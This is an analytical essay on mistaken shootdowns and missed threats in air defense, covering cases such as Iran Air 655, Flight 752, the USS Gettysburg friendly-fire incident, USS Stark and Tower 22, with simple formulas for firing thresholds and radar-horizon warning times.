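If lack of time caused most mistaken shootdowns, crews with several minutes to decide should rarely make them. Three cases in which a person decided to fire help test this. In 2020 an Iranian operator fired at an airliner less than a minute after labeling it a threat. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down another airliner after tracking it for more than six minutes. In 2024 USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets after American forces had had hours to discover that the ship's equipment was failing.

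### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down a Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran expected a counterattack and put its air defenses on their highest alert, with mobile missile launchers near the airport, but kept the airspace over Tehran open.

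Three days later, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, had been unable to reach his superior and had ten seconds to decide. According to Iran's own accident reports, he had longer. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) includes the timeline from those reports. The operator labeled the track a threat at 06:13:56. At 06:14:19 he tried to report it to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. He fired at 06:14:39, 43 seconds after labeling the track, and again at 06:15:09.

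That makes 43 seconds from label to launch, including 20 seconds waiting for an answer. The Canadian investigators found no reason to doubt these times, though they could not confirm that the operator ever made the call. They had classified intelligence but no access to the operator or the launcher's recorders. They also worked for a government that was seeking reparations from Iran because 55 of the dead were Canadian citizens.

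Forty-three seconds is long enough to evaluate one track properly if the operator has the evidence, but this operator lacked much of it. According to Iran, the launcher's direction system was off by 105 degrees, so a plane climbing out of the airport, southeast of the launcher, would have seemed to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment of the kind this launcher may have carried can use a different radio band from civilian transponders. The operator could have watched the screen for another minute without discovering either problem. The direction error did not affect height or speed, so he might have noticed that the object was climbing and flying more slowly than a cruise missile, though the Canadian team did not know how precisely this launcher displayed height.

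The Iranian military had better evidence elsewhere. It had been approving every departure from the airport since about four in the morning, and by Iran's account it cleared this flight almost 20 minutes before the launch. Iran has not disclosed whether anyone passed this information to the missile crews. If the link to the coordination center was down, more time would not have helped unless the link recovered.

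Iranian procedure prohibited the operator from firing without approval, even if headquarters did not respond, but he fired anyway. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran on this point. A launcher that physically could not fire without a signal from headquarters would have saved the airliner, but it would have been useless against a real cruise missile whenever communications failed.

The second missile is further evidence that a shortage of time was not the only problem. The first flew for 17 seconds, and experts told the Canadian team that the operator could probably have stopped it at any point by cutting off its radar guidance. Another 13 seconds passed between the first explosion and the second launch. In that half minute the operator apparently learned only that his target was still flying, which did not help him identify it.

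The easiest time to catch the mistake was before the plane took off. Iran dates the direction error to 04:54, when the crew moved the launcher 100 meters, and claims it then stayed on standby until 06:07. The Canadian team doubted that a unit on the highest alert would have sat inactive for more than an hour. Four other airliners left the airport between the move and Flight 752's departure. If the radar was on, comparing any one of their tracks with the airport's departures would have exposed the error. The team inferred from Iran's stated procedures that the crew and its commanders had very likely discussed those flights and missed the error. No record of such conversations is public.

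### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data recordings to reconstruct what the crew's consoles had displayed.

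The first missile hit 7 minutes and 8 seconds after the ship detected the plane. Captain Will Rogers had known about the possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. General George Crist, the regional commander who reviewed the investigation, counted only the plane's final approach to within ten nautical miles and put the captain's actual decision window at less than a minute. The window was therefore under one minute, about four minutes or about seven minutes, depending on how it is measured.

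Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of his ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment around the control room. He considered the boats the more immediate danger and relied on an experienced officer to advise him about aircraft.

The crew's first mistake was misidentifying the plane. The airliner answered IFF queries with a civilian code for the whole flight. But the sailor checking it had selected it as it left the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used. His console did not follow the plane automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it stayed set to receive replies from the area around the runway. A military reply, probably from an aircraft on the ground, appeared on his display as if the airliner had sent it. The code matched one used by Iranian F-14 fighters, and the label "F-14" spread over the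 ship's internal voice network.

The military reply did not appear again. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the rest of the team, recalled querying the plane again and getting only a civilian reply, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14.

The second mistake concerned altitude. The ship's system showed the plane climbing steadily, and Rogers received correct altitudes until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the same petty officer began reporting that it was descending. When the first missile left the ship, the system showed the plane at 12,950 feet and 385 knots. Several crew members remembered about 7,800 feet, and the ship's later report gave its speed as 445 knots. The large screens in front of Rogers did not display altitude. His air adviser could have read it from a console in a second or two but did not look, and told investigators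 that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him.

Rogers had already given himself extra time. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the plane turned away. When it reached that distance, his adviser asked to shoot, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. At the plane's speed, this gave him about another minute and a half, during which he received the false report of a descent. Three other members of the crew supported the report, though Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached the conclusion independently. An officer had earlier told Rogers that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge it.

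The crew also had time to consult the commander of American forces in the Gulf, who agreed to the engagement on condition that the ship warn the plane first. But he had no live data of his own and had to accept the ship's identification of the plane. The ship then broadcast warnings on emergency frequencies, some addressed to an "Iranian F-14". The airliner's pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening, and even if he had heard the warnings, he might not have known they were meant for him. His silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility, but the crew treated it as significant.

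About 18 nautical miles away, the frigate USS Sides tracked the same plane, and its captain judged it no threat. It was not going to pass close to his ship, it was emitting no fighter radar signals, and he did not think an F-14 was much of a danger to ships. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a civilian flight. Vincennes had been given tactical control of Sides a few minutes earlier, and nothing in the published timeline indicates that this judgment ever reached Rogers. (It was also an easier judgment for a ship that the plane was not approaching.)

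The reviewers disagreed about whether accurate reports would have prevented the shootdown. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. He argued that a plane at 13,000 feet and nine nautical miles away could still have attacked, and that the crew would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching much as they treated an F-14. Crowe was right that a climb does not prove a plane harmless, but Rogers had already held fire once because just one expected sign of an attack was missing, so learning that the plane was still climbing might have made him wait again.

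Investigators also disagree about why the crew misread the altitude. Fogarty's medical advisers blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit new data to what they already expect. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) argues that stress mattered less than a failure to tell two aircraft apart, which supports Rogers's explanation. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131. In Fogarty's timeline, an operator called up the old number about two minutes before the launch and got a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed in the ship's later report. Fogarty nevertheless ruled out a track mix-up in the data link between ships. On either explanation, the correct altitude was available on the ship's consoles throughout, and the people advising Rogers did not use it.

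### USS Gettysburg

The decision window in the Gettysburg case is not public. According to Marine Corps Times, the Navy's 152-page investigation found that the cruiser fired two missiles at returning Super Hornets within about a minute. The first destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

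The captain had seconds to decide, but his sources of information had been failing for much longer. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. The watch did not know about the IFF fault, and observers aboard Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The War Zone also reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. Each of these sources could have exposed an error in the others, but several were failing at once.

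The cruiser had also spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, meaning that the captain's team did not press him hard enough to reconsider. People called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored or did not hear them.

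The strike group's staff also had authority. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, its lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed cruise missile was. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer monitoring events for the group, did not order a stop until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

Both missiles had launched by 11:26, before most of those five minutes had passed, so the delay was not a decision window for the ship. An order to halt within the first minute might have prevented the second shot, but a later one could only have protected the third jet and any others still in the air. Even so, a staff that could order a halt had received clear evidence of a mistake, and minutes passed without an order.

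Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy has focused much of its response on information and training. Officials also found the IFF software problem on other ships. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives.

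### When more time helps

| Case | Time available | How the shot was fired | Information that could have stopped it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752 | 10 s by Iran's first account, at least 43 s by its later timeline | By the operator, without the approval that procedure required | The flight's departure clearance, held elsewhere in the military | Airliner destroyed, 176 killed |
| Iran Air 655 | About 3 min 40 s for the captain, 7 min 8 s from detection to impact | On the captain's decision, with a firing key | The climb and civilian IFF code, on the ship's own consoles | Airliner destroyed, 290 killed |
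| USS Gettysburg | Not public | On the captain's decision, Aegis setting not public | Reports of the IFF and Link 16 faults, and the jets' true positions | One jet destroyed, one narrowly missed, no deaths |

More time can prevent a mistaken shootdown if it brings evidence from a different source than the mistaken label, and if someone with the authority to stop the shot acts on it. The Iranian operator never got such evidence. Aboard Vincennes, the crew had it, but the captain heard a false version. In the Gettysburg case, the strike group's staff received evidence but did not act on it quickly. By contrast, in the case of the British Tornado shot down in 2003, a delay alone would probably have produced new evidence when the software relabeled the jet.

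The chance of catching a mistake can be written as:

chance of catching it = e × r × a

The chance of catching a mistake is e × r × a, where e is the chance that independent evidence arrives in time, r is the chance that someone recognizes what it means, and a is the chance that a person with authority acts on it. A longer window mainly raises e. If e is 40 percent in a 30-second window and 90 percent in a three-minute one, and r and a are each 50 percent, the longer window raises the chance of catching a mistake from 10 percent to about 23 percent. Keeping the 30-second window but increasing r and a to 90 percent each would raise it to 32 percent. Doing both would raise it to 73 percent.

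These percentages are invented, but because the three numbers are multiplied, extra minutes can achieve little in a badly organized control room, and good organization can't fully replace time. If a supersonic missile leaves nine seconds and the only independent evidence takes 20 seconds to obtain, e is zero and so is the product, whatever the other two numbers are.

More time can also do harm. In the minutes after the first IFF reading on Vincennes, the F-14 label spread from one console to the whole team, and later reports seemed to confirm it. Repeated reports of a false missile track similarly reinforced the error before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

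Three American F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, reportedly shot down by a Kuwaiti fighter. If the reports are right, this was a case of mistaken identity caused by human error, with no automated launcher involved.

### Correct decisions to hold fire

These cases cannot establish how much safer a longer window is, because investigators studied them only after a mistaken shootdown. Suppose crews wrongly suspect 1,000 harmless aircraft when they have minutes to decide and 50 when they have seconds, and shoot down one in each group. Each group then contributes one case, although the risk to a suspected aircraft is 20 times as high when time is short. Iran Air 655 shows that several minutes may not be enough, but longer windows may still reduce the risk.

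A fair comparison would include the times crews suspected a harmless aircraft and correctly held fire. Such decisions seldom leave a public record because no aircraft is lost. Some appear in the Vincennes investigation only because Vincennes then shot the plane down. They include the judgment aboard Sides that the plane was not a threat, and Rogers's correct decision to hold fire as it passed the 20-mile line, which he reversed a minute and a half later.

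The same investigation counted 150 radio challenges by American ships in the Gulf during the month before the shootdown, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. The report mentions no shootdown among them. On July 2, the day before the disaster, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that its crew considered potentially threatening. Challenges like these show crews using time to get an answer or a change of course before deciding, although they are not vetoes, because in most cases nobody had proposed a shot.

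Getting that evidence can itself be dangerous. On June 8, 1988, USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing in Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

Other possible examples are harder to interpret. If the Iranian launcher was operating all night, as the Canadian team believed, its crew may have watched four airliners take much the same route as Flight 752 and held fire each time. If it was on standby, as Iran claims, the crew had no decision to make about those flights. The Marine Corps Times and War Zone accounts do not explain why Gettysburg did not fire at the third jet. Someone may have stopped the shot, or the track may have changed before anyone had to.

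First reports can also make a mistake look like a success. The crew of the Vincennes initially reported shooting down an F-14. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The recordings contradicted both claims. If the target had been a military aircraft on a harmless flight and nobody had examined the recordings, the shootdown might have gone into the statistics as justified.

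To measure how much extra time helps, a navy would need a record of every track its crews seriously considered engaging, including how long they had, what they checked and what the object turned out to be. Much of the raw data has existed for decades. In 1988 the recordings from Vincennes were detailed enough for investigators to work out which tracks many of the operators had selected and what their consoles had displayed, second by second.

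## What happens when people hold fire or react too late?

A crew that avoids shooting down friendly aircraft can still lose its own ship by failing to stop an attack. Missiles and a drone killed 64 people in the attacks on HMS Sheffield (1982), USS Stark (1987), INS Hanit (2006) and the Tower 22 base (2024). The defenses that might have saved them were off, on standby, unused or never supplied. Nobody in any of the four cases recognized the incoming weapon in time and decided to let it through.

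### Four attacks without a shot

On May 4, 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired sea-skimming Exocet missiles at the British destroyer HMS Sheffield. Key Military's *HMS Sheffield Tragedy* puts the launch at around 11:00, about three hours after an Argentine patrol plane first found the ship. A nearby British ship, HMS Glasgow, had spotted the jets, but Sheffield's anti-air warfare officer was having coffee in the wardroom and his deputy had gone to the toilet. When the crew recalled the officer, he did not believe the missiles could reach the ship, according to the military news site Sandboxx. The attack killed 20 people and injured 26.

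The board of inquiry, quoted in UK Defence Journal, thought it "might have been possible to frustrate the attack" if Sheffield's crew had quickly done everything right. That would not necessarily have meant shooting down the missile. The archive summary of the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* minute on countermeasures to Exocet describes weapons that destroy the missile as ineffective, and instead mentions jamming, early warning and chaff, which Sheffield did not release.

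The crew of USS Stark had far more information. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the American frigate with two Exocets in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp reconstructed the attack minute by minute in a report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | Stark's radar detects the jet about 70 miles away |
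| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to send a standard radio warning, and the officer in charge answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The jet turns toward the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile, and a lookout mistakes the flash for something on the surface |
| 21:08 | The jet fires again while the crew sends two radio warnings and arms the chaff launchers |
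| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The crew had 11 minutes between detecting the jet and the first hit, including four after the jet turned and about two after it launched the first missile. They spent most of this time assuming that the pilot would fly past, and prepared to collect data for a routine report. The ship's Phalanx gun stayed on standby throughout, and its operator had left for the toilet at 20:50. The rules of engagement did not require this restraint and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

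An analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, an association of naval professionals, explains why the crew was relaxed. Iraq was practically an ally, and its aircraft flew over American warships every day. In the previous nine months, Iraqi pilots had flown 330 missions like this one and struck 40 ships, none of them American. Commanders had warned Stark about indiscriminate attacks, but they also wanted to avoid a rash shot at a friendly jet. One sailor had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because, he later said, it went off too easily.

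If crews had shot down every Iraqi jet on such a mission, they would have killed about 330 pilots to save Stark's 37 sailors. But Stark's crew had options besides shooting down the jet. Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. At 39 miles, Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship to give its weapons a clear shot, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward Coontz, and nobody fired.

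It is less certain that automatic mode would have saved Stark. The missiles came in near the edge of the Phalanx's coverage, and the ship's sensors may not have detected them. Sharp was more confident, concluding that the combat system, properly used, could have prevented even the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

About an hour before a missile hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit, an officer switched off some of the ship's defenses without telling its commander, according to Ynetnews' *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. Hezbollah hit the ship with a C-802 cruise missile at 20:45 on July 14, 2006, about ten miles off Lebanon, and killed four sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) lists 64 Barak defensive missiles, a Phalanx gun, jammers and decoys aboard. At the speed assumed earlier for a subsonic sea-skimmer, the missile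 would have taken about a minute to cover ten miles, so the important decision, to switch off defenses, came before anyone could have seen it.

That officer's mistake had a wider cause. The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack* reports that senior naval officers admitted the Barak system was off because they had not known Hezbollah had such missiles. A crew that expects no missiles has little reason to keep its defenses ready, and it may worry more about hitting friendly aircraft.

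When Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, was attacked on January 28, 2024, it had no missile or gun to fire at a drone. It had only electronic equipment for disabling drones or throwing them off course. The Washington Post (2025), which obtained the Army's investigation of the attack, reported that four months earlier the Army had denied the base a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training.

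Just after 4 a.m., the base received a report that local militias were discussing a drone attack. At 5:31, an unknown object appeared on the radar while the watch team was following an American drone's landing. Four minutes later the object, an attack drone, hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The team could have ordered everyone to take cover in those four minutes, but nobody had assessed the object as a threat. An enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer, and investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

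Flying's *Report Cites Drone Mix-Up in Attack That Killed 3 Soldiers* gives an early explanation, that the defenders confused the attacker with a returning American drone. But in the later investigation, the troops on watch remembered two objects that they took for birds or considered too far away to matter, and some thought the American drone had distracted them. They may never have examined the attacker's track closely enough to confuse it with the American drone.

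Sometimes operators have no chance to decide whether to fire. On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). A loudspeaker had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes before the strike. No operator could have stopped this drone by deciding faster. What mattered was where commanders stationed the soldiers and how they protected them, and officers told the news agency that commanders had known the port lacked defenses against drones.

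### USS Gravely

Two days after the Tower 22 attack, the destroyer USS Gravely nearly became another such case. Houthi forces fired a cruise missile toward the Red Sea at about 11:30 p.m., and the ship's Phalanx destroyed it about a mile away. Nobody was hurt. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 kilometers per hour, or 306 meters per second. At that speed, it was about five seconds from the ship.

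The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* cites officials who told CNN that American destroyers had previously stopped these missiles at eight miles or more. That distance would have left about 42 seconds, enough for another shot if the first had missed. A defense official confirmed the close call to Navy Times (2024) but would not explain why the crew had used the gun instead of a longer-range weapon. The ship may have detected the missile late, an earlier interceptor may have missed, or someone may have hesitated.

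The gun's mode is not public either. In the typical automatic engagement described earlier, Phalanx opens fire at about two miles. This missile would have taken only about five seconds to fly from there to the point where the gun destroyed it. A person could have approved the shot while the missile was farther out, but could hardly have considered it in those five seconds alone.

### How sure must a crew be before it fires?

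The earlier comparison of the two defaults also gives a threshold for a single shot that a crew must take now or not at all. Let p be the chance that the track is hostile, F the number of people a wrong shot would kill, and M the number a missed threat would kill. Firing minimizes expected deaths when (1 − p)F is less than pM, or:

p > F/(F + M)

If a missile could kill 300 people aboard a large warship, and the contact might instead be a friendly two-person aircraft, firing minimizes expected deaths once the probability that the contact is a missile exceeds 2/302, or about 0.7 percent. If the contact might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, as Iran Air 655 was, the threshold is 290/590, or about 49 percent. At the lower threshold, the crew would kill as many people as it saved, shooting down 150 friendly jets for every missile it stopped.

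The 300 deaths are close to a worst case. The attacks on the three ships killed far fewer people, and using their death tolls for M raises the threshold considerably.

| Deaths if the threat gets through | Threshold if the track might be a two-person aircraft | Threshold if it might be an airliner with 290 aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as on Hanit | 33% | 99% |
| 20, as on Sheffield | 9% | 94% |
| 37, as on Stark | 5% | 89% |
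| 300 | 0.7% | 49% |

A captain cannot know in advance which row applies, and should use the average across all the possible effects of a hit. A captain who considers only the worst outcome will fire too readily.

Captains may not know F either. Suppose a harmless track has a 90 percent chance of being a two-person jet and a 10 percent chance of being the airliner. The average F is then about 31, and with 300 lives at stake on the ship, the threshold rises from 0.7 percent to about 9 percent. A little civilian traffic can therefore raise the threshold a lot, even if most nearby aircraft are military.

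The formula leaves out the chance that an interceptor misses, but this doesn't change the threshold if it is equally likely to miss a missile and a friendly aircraft. It also leaves out a second layer of defense, which does change the threshold. If a ship's close-in gun would stop half the missiles that got past its interceptors, M would fall from 300 to 150, and the two thresholds would rise to 1.3 and 66 percent. Gravely's gun gave the ship's crew some protection of this kind, but few captains would want to rely on it.

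The formula also treats the decision as now or never, although a crew can often wait. Suppose waiting would settle what the track is, but would reduce the chance of stopping a real missile by d. Firing at once is then better only when:

p > F/(F + dM)

At the last useful moment, d is 1 and the formula is the same as before. If waiting lowers the chance of stopping the missile by only 20 percentage points, the thresholds for firing at once are about 3 percent for the two-person aircraft and 83 percent for the airliner. A crew that is 60 percent sure it faces a missile rather than the airliner would cause 116 expected deaths by firing now and 180 by never firing. Waiting would reduce the expected deaths to 36 if it revealed for certain which one the crew faced. In practice it seldom does so completely, and the crew of USS Vincennes received a false report during the extra time.

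The law also doesn't let a crew decide by adding up lives. The laws of war require people who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A crew that could still check whether a track is an airliner can't skip the check just because the calculation comes out slightly in favor of firing. The formula also leaves out political consequences, such as those of killing a friendly country's pilot.

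### Why crews learn to fire early

When a ship faces a missile and only military aircraft are nearby, the low threshold for firing and the chance of a second shot if the first misses are strong arguments for firing early. In a saturation attack, a crew that stops to examine each track may run out of time for the rest.

Career consequences can push officers in the same direction. Stark's captain and the officer in charge of its control room were reprimanded and left the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. After the Hanit attack, the Israeli navy removed the officer who had turned off the Barak system from his post and barred him from serving on ships, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*. But the British fleet commander decided against disciplining anyone from Sheffield, according to Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament.

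The crew of Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 about 14 months after the attack on Stark. In his endorsement of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral Crowe listed "the STARK tragedy" among the incidents in the background to the shootdown. Captain Rogers had good reason to know what could happen to a ship that waited, though this doesn't prove that the attack on Stark made him fire.

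Training to fire early works badly when most tracks are harmless. If a crew faces as many missiles as friendly aircraft, each track has a 50 percent chance of being hostile before anyone has looked at it. For a ship with 300 lives at stake, that is already above the thresholds for firing at a possible two-person jet and at a possible airliner. In Iraq in 2003, there were some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, with the same 300 lives at stake, evidence would have to be about 27 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft to justify firing at the possible jet, and almost 3,900 times as likely for the possible airliner.

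Suppose the software labels every real missile correctly but also mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. With 4,000 friendly flights per missile, four out of five missile labels would be false. The label would still justify firing if the only other possibility was a two-person jet, but not if it was an airliner.

The Patriot crews' record in 2003, nine real missiles in 11 engagements, was much better than this. It was also far above the threshold for firing when the target might be a two-person aircraft and hundreds of lives are at stake. Counting lives alone, a policy of firing on the label could be defended even though it killed three friendly airmen. But it meant firing on the Tornado without using the minute in which the label would probably have changed, and it would have been much harder to defend with airliners overhead.

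Many of the steps that crews neglected in the attacks described here would have killed nobody if the track had been harmless. For a radio warning, a cloud of chaff or an order to take cover, F is close to zero, so even a small suspicion justifies acting. Sending 350 people at Tower 22 to the bunkers because of a bird would have disturbed their sleep. Doing it for every bird would eventually teach them to ignore the alarm, much as the sailor on Stark had switched his off.

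## How much of the time limit is physics, and how much is chosen?

Once a missile appears on the screen, the crew cannot raise the antenna, move the ship or rewrite the rules of engagement. Someone could have done all three earlier, so how much of a short window we attribute to physics depends partly on how far back we look for choices.

### Who sets each term

The decision window depends partly on the threat's speed, which the defender can't control. The Earth's curve and the radar's height both limit how far away the threat can be detected, but the defender chooses the radar's height. Designers and commanders also choose the interceptor, how far away it must hit the threat, and the number of shots.

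The table changes one of these at a time for the ship in the earlier sea-skimmer example.

| Change | Time to decide, subsonic missile (280 m/s) | Time to decide, supersonic missile (850 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 s | 9 s |
| Interceptor twice as fast | 67 s | 13 s |
| Tracking and launch in 5 s instead of 10 | 69 s | 14 s |
| Hit the missile at 2 km instead of 5 | 79 s | 17 s |
| Antenna at 40 m instead of 20 | 91 s | 18 s |
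| Keep time for a second shot | 47 s | None |
| Keep time for a second and a third shot | 23 s | None |
| Use the radar of another ship 50 km closer to the threat | 4 min | 68 s |
| Use a radar at 9,000 m | 23 min | 7.5 min |

Faster hardware adds only a few seconds to the time available. Letting the missile come closer before intercepting it adds more, but debris from a missile destroyed at 2 kilometers may still hit the ship. Moving the radar adds by far the most time.

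Policy can also affect how far away a missile must be intercepted. According to the Defense Science Board, the coalition in Iraq in 2003 wanted Patriot to protect large areas and to hit missiles high up in case they carried chemical warheads. In the earlier example of a short-range ballistic missile, requiring an intercept 25 kilometers away instead of 15 cuts the time to decide from 25 seconds to 9.

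Designers face a similar trade-off when they decide how much evidence the software needs before it labels a track. Another 5 seconds of radar data should make the label more reliable, but it leaves the crew facing the supersonic missile with 4 seconds instead of 9.

### Raising the radar

The strongest evidence against treating the sea-skimmer's window as fixed is what happens when the radar goes up in an aircraft. At 9,000 meters, the horizon for a missile flying at 5 meters is:

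4.12(√9,000 + √5) ≈ 400 km

For a missile flying 5 meters above the sea, the radar horizon is about 28 kilometers from the ship's antenna and about 400 from an aircraft. If the missile travels at 280 meters per second, moving the radar from the ship to the aircraft raises the time from detection to impact from about 100 seconds to about 24 minutes. Flying low also helps the attacker much less against the aircraft's radar. Descending from 100 meters to 5 reduces the ship's horizon from 60 kilometers to 28, but the aircraft's only from 432 to 400.

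CSIS missile defense analysts Rumbaugh and Karako (2021) give similar figures for a target at an altitude of 300 feet. A sensor 10 feet off the ground can detect it from about 25 nautical miles away. The range increases to 144 nautical miles for a sensor on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet, and to 323 for one on an aircraft at 60,000 feet.

The 24 minutes is an upper limit because it assumes that the radar can pick out a small missile against the waves from hundreds of kilometers away, and that the attacker launched it from that far. If the launch is 120 kilometers from the ship, the crew's decision time is about 6.5 minutes for the subsonic missile and 2 minutes for the supersonic one, even with perfect detection. That is still roughly six times and twelve times, respectively, what the crew would have with the ship's own radar.

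An airborne radar can warn the ship, which then waits to fire until its own radar can guide the interceptor. It can also supply data good enough for the ship to fire while the target is still below the ship's horizon. The U.S. Navy tested the second use in Hawaii in early 1996. Because the necessary radars were too heavy for an aircraft, engineers put them on a mountain site 3,800 feet up. *Mountain Top*, by Zinger and Krill, describes how the cruiser USS Lake Erie fired at three low-flying drones and intercepted all three, the first time any ship had intercepted targets beyond its horizon.

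In the third firing, the fire control radar on the mountain could not pick up the drone because the signal had faded. The network alerted the ship, and the operator ordered the engagement again once the drone had left the area of poor signal. If the window had been only a few seconds, the operator might not have had time for a second attempt.

Engineers had been studying the idea since the mid-1970s. Zinger and Krill describe its benefit as time for additional engagements. A navy that gains ten minutes this way can use them all for more shots, leaving the operator no more time to think than before.

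Some ships have had airborne radar for decades. The US Navy calls the latest E-2C radar plane, linked with Aegis ships, the cornerstone of its missile defense at sea. USS Gettysburg's carrier group also had E-2s, but the one overhead was reportedly having radar trouble when the cruiser shot down an American jet.

Some ground radars detect targets beyond the horizon by bouncing signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they could give hours of warning of cruise missiles, but not a detailed picture of the threat. Such a warning is enough to bring a crew to its stations or send people to shelters, but deciding whether to fire at a particular track requires more detail.

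### What the extra minutes cost

One aircraft cannot stay up all day, so continuous radar watch from the air takes several. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes costs for Congress, estimated what it would take to watch continuously for cruise missiles at 300 feet around the contiguous United States. Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021) lists the alternatives: 124 radar planes flying 31 orbits, 64 high-altitude drones flying 23, 75 tethered balloon systems at 50 sites, 78 satellites, or 150 ground radar sites. The radar plane option requires four planes for each one in the air. A single base or group of ships would need only one orbit, but still several planes, with crews, fuel and maintenance.

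CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* estimates that the cheapest complete defenses, including interceptors and fighters, would cost roughly $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years. It also warns that defenders would have to tell missiles from the many civilian aircraft in American airspace, and that any delay would use up the little time they had. Defenders would therefore need some of the minutes an elevated radar gains to sort the extra traffic it detects.

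Balloons are cheaper to keep aloft. JLENS, an Army project, used pairs of them at 10,000 feet. Karako and Williams (2016) explain that one balloon watched a wide area while the other carried a more precise radar to lock on to targets. But in 2015 a prototype broke loose in bad weather and drifted hundreds of miles before crashing in Pennsylvania. The accident discouraged further investment, although the military has used smaller balloons successfully to protect bases in Afghanistan.

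Radar planes are also valuable targets, especially when parked. On March 27, 2026, an Iranian missile and drone attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia hit an American E-3, a large radar plane. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Iran had by then struck radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at seven or more American bases. Two weeks earlier, five of the tankers that refuel such planes had been listed as damaged.

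By October, an Associated Press investigation had documented more than 115 strikes on 26 sites, and American forces had moved aircraft out of the Persian Gulf, according to Ynetnews' *First the radars, then the rest* (2026). A plane based farther away spends more of each flight getting to its station, so keeping one overhead takes more planes. Ground radars are no safer, because they stay in one place and their signals reveal their position. Rumbaugh and Karako consider many small airborne sensors harder to disable than a few large ground radars.

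But every separate sensor needs a link to the weapon. The Defense Science Board, writing about Patriot's use in 2003, said the links and software that air defense systems need to share and match their tracks "are simply not there", although people tend to assume the systems do this routinely. It found that a battery could be "very much alone". The links have since improved. In a July 2021 test of the Army's new command network, an F-35 fighter supplied data for a Patriot engagement.

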